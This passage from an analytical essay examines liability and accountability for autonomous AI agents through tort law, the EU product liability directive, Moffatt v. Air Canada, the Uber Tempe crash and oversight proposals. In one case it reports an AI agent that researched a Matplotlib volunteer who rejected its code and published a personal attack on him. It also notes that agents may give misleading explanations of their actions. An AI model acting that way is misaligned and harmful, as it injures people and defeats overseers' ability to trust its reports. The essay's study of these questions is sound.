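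Other bills would block A-corps directly. Ohio's House Bill 469 would prevent an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and Missouri's *HB 1769* contains a similar ban. In April 2026 the Ohio House still listed its bill as in committee.

The Regulatory Review argues that such laws should expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless legislators renew them. Until then, companies would be unable to blame their software, and legislators would have to reconsider the laws as the technology changed. If the main worry is that owners will escape liability, requiring companies to have enough capital or insurance would be a more precise remedy than Ohio's ban, which would do nothing for the victim of an underfunded company with a human manager.

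### Whether an A-corp's losses justify AI authority

When an A-corp pays damages, its owner loses money. Whether its AI managers lose anything depends on their goals and on what the owner lets them do with the A-corp's money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owner could take all of that money as dividends and close the A-corp. They think the owner might instead let successful managers spend some of it on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

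Suppose she lets the manager use $30,000 of the $300,000 in this way. If the manager's only goal is to fill orders for parts, the whole $300,000 helps it, and any fine is a setback. If it cares only about some other project, only the $30,000 matters to it, and skipping the safety check adds only $60 a month to its expected loss. The A-corp's accounts would look the same in both cases, so they can't show how much the manager has at stake.

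For now, an A-corp's losses don't justify giving its AI managers authority on the ground that the managers themselves are exposed to risk. That justification would require evidence for the premises above from agents with real budgets and lasting goals.

The money can still justify some authority, because it is available to pay victims whatever the managers' goals are. With $300,000 set aside, the A-corp could reasonably make purchases that might cause up to $300,000 of harm in total, as an agent backed by a bond could. If its owner wanted it to buy load-bearing brackets, she would have to put in another $1,700,000, insure the difference, or accept personal liability for it and show that she could pay.

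## How the principle compares with liability

Liability law usually takes the distribution of control as given and decides who pays when something goes wrong. Matching authority to exposure instead starts with what each party could lose and uses that to decide how much control the party should have. If the parts-buying agent orders a weak bracket that injures someone, a court can make the manufacturer pay for the injury, but it won't normally ask whether the manufacturer was rich enough to use such an agent. An authority limit would have settled that question before the agent placed its first order.

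The principle and liability overlap in practice, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents will restrict its agents in advance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI lawsuits, explains that liability lets people who have suffered harm recover their losses, and that the risk of having to pay makes others behave reasonably.

Suppose the manufacturer runs the $3,000 safety check, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a $2,000,000 injury. For another $1,500 a month, a human buyer could take over the load-bearing parts and bring that chance close to zero. If the manufacturer has to pay for every injury, the human buyer saves it about $2,000 a month in expected payouts, so it takes those parts away from the agent without any regulator setting a limit. But if it expects victims to recover less than 75% of their losses on average,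 leaving the agent in charge costs it less.

### Rules for placing a loss

Under negligence, a person or company pays for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that courts could compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. The safety check costs $3,000 a month and prevents $4,000 of expected injuries, so skipping it is negligent by this test.

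When an AI system made the choice, the victim has to prove that a person or company was careless, which can be hard. The manufacturer may, for example, have tested the agent too little or given it access that it didn't need. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, points out that existing rules often require that someone could control or foresee what the system did. In her example from German contract law, if a software agent breaks a contract and the operator can show that the operator itself broke no obligation, the other party has to bear the loss.

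Negligence law can therefore work against the principle. The more freedom a company gives its agent, the easier it may be for the company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the result, so its exposure may fall as the agent's authority grows.

Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it set the charges. The victim must still show that the blasting caused the crack, but not that the company should have foreseen it. This helps with AI systems, whose choices are often hard to explain even afterwards. However, most strict liability rules cover only particular activities or products, so a victim can't count on one applying.

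An employer usually pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is a natural model for AI agents, although they don't quite fit the legal definition of an agent. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* quotes the standard American definition, in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and it is unclear what would count as its consent.

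Courts would also have to decide what the agent had permission to do. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which websites are acceptable or whether the agent may delegate to other agents. A court can ask what a human agent reasonably understood his instructions to mean, but that is harder to ask about software.

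An employer's liability also depends on the employee having done something wrong. If software can't be negligent, the employer isn't liable on this basis. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a reasonable human buyer would have ordered the same bracket.

Legislators could also change the definitions. Waltermann argues that law is a human construction, so it can make an AI system legally responsible without first settling whether the system "really" acts. The law could hold the system's owner responsible at the same time, which would stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming the machine. But a judgment against an AI agent helps the victim only if the agent has money to pay it, as an A-corp would.

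In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This usually means that whoever could avoid the accident at the lowest cost should pay for the loss, whether or not they deserve blame.

Suppose 50 manufacturers use copies of the agent, and its developer could correct the way it reads load ratings for $20,000 a month. If this would prevent as many injuries as the safety checks, which cost the 50 firms $150,000 a month, the developer is the cheapest avoider and should bear the loss. If the loss fell on the manufacturers instead, they could each pay the developer $400 a month to make the correction, but 50 firms might never reach an agreement. To apply the test, a court would need to know both costs, and perhaps only the developer knows what the correction costs.

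Calabresi's idea of assigning the loss to whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply is close to matching exposure to authority, because being able to prevent an accident cheaply is a form of control. But it assigns the loss to that party even if they can't pay for it. A start-up with $500,000 could easily be the cheapest avoider of a $2,000,000 injury.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid paying for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it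 linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel.

Moffatt relied on the reply, bought flights for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a partial refund on November 17. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The words about a separate entity are Rivers's, but a news report quoted by the California committee attributes them to the airline.

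Rivers treated the chatbot as simply part of Air Canada's website. He then applied the usual test for negligent misrepresentation and found that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- The information was misleading.
- Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

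Rivers blamed Air Canada for its own carelessness, so he didn't need to decide whether a chatbot can be a legal agent. The airline supplied no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, and he found it careless without any. The result is close to strict liability, but a company that could document months of testing might do better. A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and because the chatbot only gave out wrong information, the case offers little guidance on an agent that spends money or chooses parts.

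A limit based on exposure would have allowed Air Canada to use the chatbot, since the airline can easily repay a few hundred dollars. The harder problem is that most passengers probably wouldn't spend months emailing an airline and then file a claim, as Moffatt did. If 10,000 people had lost $650 each, the total would be $6.5 million, but Air Canada would pay only a small part of it and would have little reason to correct the chatbot.

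### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

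An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Since this can be very difficult to prove about an AI system, the directive makes it easier in two main ways. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

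Exposure under these rules depends on control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software that it can still update. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A company therefore can't reduce its exposure just by giving its product more freedom, though it might be able to under negligence.

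A company still doesn't have to pay if it proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence might protect the developer of an AI system that failed in a completely new way, although member states may remove it for particular types of product.

Control can also pass to someone else. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. If a firm retrained its purchasing agent so heavily that the agent posed new dangers, the firm might be liable for the agent as if it had built it.

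The rules protect only individuals, and only against death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Moffatt couldn't have relied on them, because an overpaid fare is a purely financial loss.

The European Union's approach is almost the opposite of a ceiling on authority. Neither a contract nor a national law may cap what a company owes an injured person, but the company doesn't have to show that it could pay before it sells the product. If the company becomes insolvent, a member state may, but need not, compensate the victims through a special scheme.

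A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depended on someone being at fault. Its main provisions included powers for courts to request evidence from AI providers and a presumption of causation under certain conditions, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission approved the directive in 2022 but signalled in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, records its official withdrawal in October 2025.

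The withdrawal matters most when a company gives a well-made system too much authority. Suppose a warehouse lets a scheduling agent send forklifts through an area full of pedestrians. If the agent works exactly as its developer promised, it isn't defective, and an injured pedestrian has to rely on the negligence law of the country where she lives or works.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

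California bars the kind of argument that Rivers rejected. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the legislation was preventive. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude all evidence about the AI system. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Amendments on September 2, 2025 clarified this, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

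If the parts-buying agent orders a weak bracket, the manufacturer cannot argue that the agent acted autonomously. It may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the order, which will often be nearly the same defense. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that it was unclear how courts would interpret the ban.

AB 316 also doesn't create strict liability. The committee explained that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Although a court can't blame the software alone, victims who can't prove their case still bear the loss.

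### The parts-buying agent under each rule

This comparison assumes that the manufacturer can afford to pay for any injury and that courts accept the safety check as reasonable care. It also assumes that a manufacturer that skips the check has to pay for every injury, because courts would struggle to tell which ones the check would have prevented.

| Manufacturer's choice | Monthly cost of precautions | Expected injuries per month | Manufacturer's expected cost under negligence | Manufacturer's expected cost under strict liability |
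|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Safety check | $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Safety check, and a human buys the load-bearing parts | $4,500 | About $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

Under negligence, the manufacturer runs the check and leaves the agent in charge of load-bearing parts. Once it has taken reasonable care, it pays nothing for the remaining injuries, so it has no financial reason to prevent them. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for those injuries too, so it reduces the agent's authority. This is better overall because it lowers the combined cost of precautions and injuries from $5,000 to $4,500.

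A court could reach the same result under negligence by ruling that it was careless to let an agent buy load-bearing parts at all. But courts tend to examine how carefully a firm did something and seldom ask whether it should have done it. Strict liability is usually the better rule when the aim is to make firms think hard about how much authority to hand over.

Under the European directive, the manufacturer would probably face strict liability. If it sells a machine with a bracket too weak for its load, the machine is defective, no matter who or what chose the bracket. The bracket's maker may owe nothing, since a bracket rated for 50 kg isn't defective just because somebody hung 200 kg from it. The injured person could also sue the agent's developer, but she would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

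A ceiling based on exposure requires only that $2,000,000 be available to cover the injury. This manufacturer has the money, so its agent may keep buying brackets, with or without the check. For a firm that can pay, a ceiling by itself therefore achieves less than strict liability.

By contrast, the judgment-proof subsidiary with only $50,000 would skip the check under either liability rule, but a ceiling would stop its agent from buying load-bearing parts. The ceiling still needs a liability rule, because money set aside for accidents doesn't help an injured person unless she has a legal right to claim it.

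### What liability does better

Liability can compensate people even if an AI system has nothing to lose. Someone injured by a weak bracket needs a person or company that the law can hold responsible and that has the money to pay her. She doesn't have to show that the system has lasting goals or would notice a fine, so liability avoids nearly all the difficult questions about whether software can bear consequences.

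Courts also set the payment after the harm, when they know how large it was. A regulator who sets a bond in advance has to guess. If the bond is $2,000,000 and the injury costs $5,000,000, the bond leaves $3,000,000 unpaid. Under uncapped liability, the manufacturer owes the whole amount.

Liability, like a full bond, leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, but it lets a small, careful firm start using an agent without first borrowing $2,000,000.

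When several companies are liable for the same damage, the European directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any of them, without having to work out how much each one contributed. The companies can then divide the cost among themselves.

### Where liability falls short

A court order to pay, like a bond, can't undo a death, and the threat of having to pay prevents one only if the company foresees the danger. An agent that has no access to load-bearing parts can't order the wrong one, even if its owner never thought about the risk. This is a strong reason to limit an agent's authority, rather than rely on lawsuits, when money can't repair the harm.

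Liability also depends on tracing the harm to someone responsible. In Arbel and colleagues' example about a home internet connection, a program identifying itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the proposed connections, but nobody will admit to running it. If investigators can't connect that program to a person or company, there may be nobody to sue.

Suppose only 60% of the people injured by wrong parts can trace the harm to the manufacturer and collect. Under strict liability, skipping the safety check costs the manufacturer $3,600 a month, while running it costs $4,200 in total, so the manufacturer skips it. If the same share of victims could collect under negligence, the manufacturer would run the check, because it would pay $3,000 with the check and $3,600 without it. But victims would also have to prove carelessness, so fewer would probably collect. If fewer than 50%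 did, the manufacturer would skip the check under negligence too.

Better records would help trace injuries. The preamble to the European directive extends the presumption of a defect to products that lack the logging equipment the law requires, which gives companies a reason to keep evidence that could be used against them. An authority limit doesn't depend on tracing each injury, although someone still has to check that companies obey it.

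The right to compensation under the directive also expires, generally ten years after the product reached the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. An injury caused by a bracket that suddenly breaks in its eleventh year would not be covered, even if the bracket had been too weak from the start.

Sometimes the company that could fix a defect doesn't pay for the harm the defect causes. Suppose a robot manufacturer buys its control software from a small developer and agrees not to recover losses from the developer. The directive permits this. An injured person could still sue the developer directly, but if she sues the manufacturer, which is probably richer, the developer pays nothing even if its software was at fault.

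The largest losses can bankrupt whoever is supposed to pay. If the developer of the parts-buying agent has $5,000,000 and is liable for the shared fault that injures one person at each of 50 firms, each victim receives only $100,000 of the $2,000,000 she is owed. A ceiling would have limited the developer to supplying two of the 50 firms until it found more backing. The other 48 would have gone without the agent, even if the fault had never appeared.

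## How the principle compares with accountability

Accountability includes a duty to explain, which exposure to loss does not. A company that owes damages, for example, can usually end the matter by paying, without explaining how the harm came about. Matching authority to exposure means trusting people with a decision because they would suffer if they chose badly, while accountability means trusting them because they must justify their choice to someone else, even if they would lose little by a bad one.

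### Actors and forums

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) uses "actor" for the person or organisation that has to explain its conduct, and "forum" for the person or body that can question and judge the actor. The forum may be a manager, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

Suppose a council's head of highways closes a bridge because she misread an inspection report. She has to tell a committee what she did and why. Its members can ask why she didn't get a second opinion, decide that she was careless, and discipline her.

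Bovens thinks this is accountability only if the committee could discipline her, even if it doesn't. Otherwise, she is only supplying information. He also counts informal consequences, such as bad publicity, and consequences imposed by someone other than the forum. For example, many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but a parliament can put pressure on a minister over an ombudsman's findings.

Accountability requires more than publishing information, because nobody in particular has to examine what is published. The manufacturer could post all 1,000 of its agent's monthly orders online and still answer to no one. Bovens also separates accountability, which normally comes after a decision, from consultation, which comes before it. The manufacturer could therefore account fully to a regulator without giving the outsiders a say in the safety check.

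### Answering for a decision without much to lose

Suppose a food inspector can close any restaurant in her city. If she closes the wrong one, its owner loses a month's revenue and she loses nothing, so the principle counts against giving her this power. But she has to record her reasons, the owner can appeal, and a tribunal can reopen the restaurant and criticise her. This accountability makes it reasonable to trust her with the power. Making her share the owner's losses could make her worse at the job, because she might hesitate to close a dangerous kitchen.

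A food inspector could still lose her job, as a dishonest trustee could, if the forum she answers to judged her conduct to be bad. The consequences a forum imposes depend on that judgment, whereas the consequences of being exposed to an outcome depend on what happens. A cook who eats his own bad oysters falls ill even if he bought them from the best supplier and stored them properly, though a forum that heard his account would probably excuse him. A forum could also dismiss an inspector who took a bribe to ignore a filthy kitchen, even if no customers fell ill.

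This difference matters a great deal for rare harms. If the manufacturer skips the safety check, nearly every month still passes without an injury, but a forum can object to the missing check in any month.

When an owner is exposed to losses but has no duty to explain them, the failure that caused them may go uncorrected. Suppose an anonymous owner posts a $2,000,000 bond for a parts-buying agent, a bracket injures someone, and the victim receives the money. Nobody can ask the owner why the agent bought that bracket, so other firms that use the same agent learn nothing from the injury. *Designing for Accountable Agents* describes four remedies that may follow an account: correcting the failure, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim, and changing practice to prevent a recurrence. The bond compensates the victim and costs the owner money, but it doesn't correct the agent.

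### The responsibility gap

Accountability requires someone who can properly answer for what happened. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines may leave us without such a person. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises his argument that people can't be responsible for behaviour they had no way of predicting, and that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do. If the machine isn't responsible either, there is a "responsibility gap".

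Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap, and emphasises the responsibility to put things right in future. Peter Königs doubts that gaps are a real problem, since existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) reject the argument that a gap might be welcome if it spares people from unfair blame. They want organisations to assign safety roles clearly in advance, partly because unclear roles are what expose people to such blame.

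The argument for a gap overlooks that people can be accountable for deciding to use a machine even when they can't predict its behaviour. A woman can't predict when her dog will bite, but if she lets it off the lead beside a playground, we can fairly ask her why. Similarly, the manufacturer's staff may not have foreseen a particular order for a weak bracket, but we can ask whoever let an unpredictable agent buy load-bearing parts to justify that decision.

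There can still be a gap in blame. If the manufacturer tested its agent thoroughly and the agent then failed in a way no one had seen before, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But somebody can still be accountable by explaining what happened, accepting questions and correcting the fault.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

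| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, and later classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking |
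| About 1 second | The driver looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Ryan and colleagues explain that the system lost its record of her path whenever it changed its classification of her, so it never worked out where she was going. Its designers had also ruled out emergency braking in cases where braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and left those cases to the driver. According to *Blind Spot*, the system alerted the driver about 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 11 feet from Herzberg.

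However, she didn't need the alert to see the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor.

It also found that Uber had contributed in several ways. People who watch an automated system that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had done too little to prevent this. Uber rarely checked the cameras that could show whether its drivers were watching the road. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one.

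The consequences did not follow this division of control:

| Party | What it controlled | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watching the road and taking over | She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation |
| Uber | The software, the braking design, staffing and supervision of drivers | Prosecutors said it was not criminally liable, and it settled the family's claim without admitting liability |
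| Arizona | The rules for testing on its roads | It received safety recommendations but no penalty |
| Driving system | Detection, steering and ordinary braking | It received no penalty, but Uber changed it |

Hu and Rong report the driver's sentence. Ryan and colleagues report Uber's legal outcome and regret that the settlement left important questions about civil liability untested.

The NTSB is an unusual forum. It can investigate and pass judgement, but it doesn't assign legal blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages. Even so, Uber made large changes. It put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and made the factory-fitted braking available again. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Arizona was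 less responsive, and twenty months after the crash the NTSB found that the state still had no process for approving tests on safety grounds.

Those changes complicate Hu and Rong's claim that the driving system "received nothing". No one punished the system, but its developers did correct it. Better detection probably did more to protect the next pedestrian than the driver's conviction, which came five years after the crash.

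### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, despite having had little control over what went wrong. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The person similarly protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame. Ryan and colleagues use the similar term "liability sink".

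Moral crumple zones also violate the principle, because a person in one has too little authority for her exposure. The fund manager who hides a rare loss has the opposite problem. Increasing her exposure doesn't correct the mismatch. If Uber had threatened its drivers with ten years in prison, they might have watched the road more closely, but they still couldn't have changed the braking design.

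Hu and Rong present Tempe as an example of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB's findings make it a mixed case, because the driver was watching a show and could probably have prevented the death. Some consequence for her seems fair. But it seems unfair that she alone received a criminal penalty, when she had control for a few seconds and Uber had spent months making decisions about design and staffing. A clearer case would be a driver who watched the road throughout but had to rely on a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact.

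Hu and Rong also apply the idea to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, because the airline could not control the chatbot's words as it produced them. This stretches the term too far, since a company can have a lot of control over a system without supervising every sentence. Air Canada chose to use a chatbot, could have tested it on questions about bereavement fares, and could have taken it off the website.

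### What a human principal needs

Hu and Rong's interim rule requires every high-stakes agent to have a human principal whose liability is proportional to her actual control. She must be able to intervene in the agent's decisions as it makes them, and she must have a power to stop it that nobody else can take away.

Under this rule, an agent that acts too quickly or too often for anyone to control is not allowed to do high-stakes work. That would exclude the parts-buying agent in its current form, because examining all 1,000 orders at two minutes each takes about 33 hours a month, and the manager has five. But if only 120 of the orders were for load-bearing parts, which are the most likely to injure someone, she could control those by examining them in four hours, while fixed limits govern the rest.

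The condition on liability is flawed if "control" means only the control that a principal chooses to exercise, because a company could then reduce its liability by neglecting oversight. Uber could have monitored its drivers but rarely did, and this should count against it. Liability should therefore follow the control that a party had or could reasonably have had. The manager who has time for only 150 orders shouldn't be blamed for the other 850, but the company that gave her five hours can be.

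Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, makes a similar proposal in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). He begins with an AI agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a free software library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a personal attack on him. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. Schiavi calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering" and thinks giving AI systems legal personhood would make it easier.

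He proposes "authorized agency" instead, which has four parts:

- An authority envelope defines what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. Permission to "use email" is too broad. Permission to send delivery queries to approved suppliers would be acceptable.
- A human-of-record, whose name is public, authorises the envelope and answers for the agent.
- Interrupt authority lets this person pause or disable the agent without having to argue for it or suffer for it at work.
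- An answerability chain connects each of the agent's actions to the person who authorised it.

Schiavi's human-of-record remains answerable even if the agent acts outside its envelope. Hu and Rong would reduce a principal's liability when she has less control, and an agent that breaks its limits is at least partly outside her control. The two positions are compatible if we separate explanation from punishment. The human-of-record should always have to explain what happened, but the severity of any punishment should depend on what she could have prevented.

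A company could also misuse the role by naming a junior employee who has no real power over the agent. She would be listed on a public register and become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over. Schiavi guards against this by requiring that the named person have real authority, so a forum should check whether she has ever refused a permission or paused the agent.

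### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim a much stronger limit on accountability. They argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no one can divide responsibility for some outcomes in a legitimate way. They define a legitimate division by four requirements:

1. Only those who helped to cause the outcome may bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share may exceed their ability to foresee the outcome.
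3. At least one participant must bear more than a trivial share.
4. The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem covers groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. It gives each agent an autonomy score, found by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of hers. If the lowest score in the loop is *a*, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. With *n* participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most

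n × (1 − a)

This total falls below 100% when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is the "accountability horizon".

Suppose the manager and the parts-buying agent respond to each other's choices, and the agent scores 0.8 on acting outside approval and 0.7 on independence. Its autonomy score is 0.56, so each of them can bear at most 44% of the responsibility, which leaves 12% unassigned. This pair is beyond the horizon for a loop of two, which is 0.5.

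The result doesn't apply if there is no loop. An agent that proposes orders to the manager without adapting to her answers in the same round of decisions can have any level of autonomy. Many simple approval systems work like this, but the exception doesn't cover an agent that learns which orders she approves without reading.

Some of the other assumptions are harder to check. The proof treats an agent's behaviour as a mixture of what a person would have wanted and the agent's own policy, although Tibebu and Shemtaga also offer a weaker alternative condition. It also assumes that the pattern of interactions stays fixed and that the loop settles into a single stable state, which may not hold for agents that keep picking new tools and partners. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they say this shows only that the model is consistent. Nobody has yet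 measured these autonomy scores in a real company.

The second requirement is a more serious problem, because it compares a share of responsibility with a probability. A manufacturer that skips the safety check can foresee only a 0.3% chance of an injury each month. If an injury follows, the manufacturer could bear at most 0.3% of the responsibility, even if its buyers were all human and nobody else was involved. By this standard, hardly anyone could be responsible for a rare accident. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below the horizon only by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 100%.

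The limit on foresight is also doubtful, because a manager can foresee the result of an agent's choice without being able to predict the choice itself. If all 40 suppliers of a bracket are running late, the manager knows the delivery will be late whichever one the agent picks.

Staying below the horizon also does not guarantee that a person answers for everything, because the theorem allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. If the score in a loop of two were 0.4, the manager could bear at most 60% of the responsibility, so the agent would have to bear the other 40%, although it might have nothing to lose and no way to repair the harm.

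Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible together. The law already does something similar when it lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of several companies. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence that accountability must fail for highly autonomous agents. It does identify a difficulty with loops, since it is hard to tell who shaped an order when the agent has adapted to the manager and she has come to rely on it.

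### Who answers for the parts-buying agent

Suppose a bracket that the agent bought breaks and injures someone. Several people should have to give an account:

| Who answers | For what | To whom | With what records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | The orders she examined or should have examined | Purchasing director | The approval log, including the time she spent on each order |
| Purchasing director, as human-of-record | Letting the agent buy load-bearing parts, and whether to run the safety check | The board and a safety regulator | The agent's signed permissions, the monthly check results and past incident reports |
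| Developer | How the agent reads load ratings | The manufacturer and the regulator | Test results and a history of each version |

The agent can help investigators by recording the load rating it read, the suppliers it rejected and the reason it gave at the time. *Designing for Accountable Agents* examines how software agents could also take part in accountability by deciding what information to keep, answering questions and improving their plans as a result. That could make an investigation much faster. But an agent can also produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it acted, so investigators need records made at the time that neither the agent nor the manufacturer can edit.

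It is reasonable to let the director decide on the safety check, even if she would lose nothing personally from an injury. Suppose the regulator reviews the check records once a year and can suspend the agent. If she skips the check to save $3,000 a month, the regulator will find out within a year. An injury would take about 28 years on average to expose the problem.

This arrangement still doesn't guarantee that the injured person receives $2,000,000, and the outsiders have a say only if the regulator listens to them. The regulator might also accept a bad argument for skipping the check. Authority here depends on the quality of the forum, just as it depends on the size of the fund when a bond backs the agent.

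### Public decisions and harms without a price

Accountability works better than exposure when there is no sensible way to make the decision-maker share the loss. An official who wrongly refuses a disabled man's benefits can't experience his loss, and fining her for each mistake might lead her to approve every claim. But she can give him her reasons, and a tribunal can reverse her decision and tell her office to change its procedures.

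A bond is less useful for harms that money can't easily measure. Shambaugh was harmed mainly by a post in which an AI agent attacked his reputation. A payment from a bond wouldn't withdraw the post or tell him who had let the agent publish it. An answerability chain would at least give him a person to ask, and interrupt authority would let that person stop the agent from writing another attack.

### Too many decisions to review

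Accountability takes people's time. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses the term "accountability lag" for the growing gap between how fast AI systems act and how fast institutions can govern them. Organisations often hide this gap by keeping a person formally in charge. In one reported case, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna used a system that let them reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients then had to appeal to dispute a rejection.

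At that speed, the purchasing manager could approve all 1,000 orders in 20 minutes. The log would show a human approval beside every order, even though she had examined none of them. A forum that checks only for signatures would miss this, so it should also ask how long she spent on the orders and how often she rejected one.

Stanford Law School suggests asking which forms of review would grow if an organisation used its AI system a hundred times as much. For the manufacturer, that would mean 12,000 orders a month for load-bearing parts. Examining those orders would take 400 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. If the company hired nobody, the manager's five hours would cover just over 1% of them.

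A forum can save time by checking a random sample of orders, but this works only for common failures. If the manufacturer skips the required paperwork on 5% of its orders, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one such order. If one order in 100,000 has a misread load rating, the same sample has only a 0.1% chance of including it. For faults that rare, limiting what the agent can buy is more reliable than asking someone to explain its purchases.

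Having to account for decisions can also make them worse. *Designing for Accountable Agents* cites a warning from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen that people who expect to justify themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. The manager might stay with a mediocre supplier because no one would question it, rather than switch to a better one and have to defend the choice if anything went wrong.
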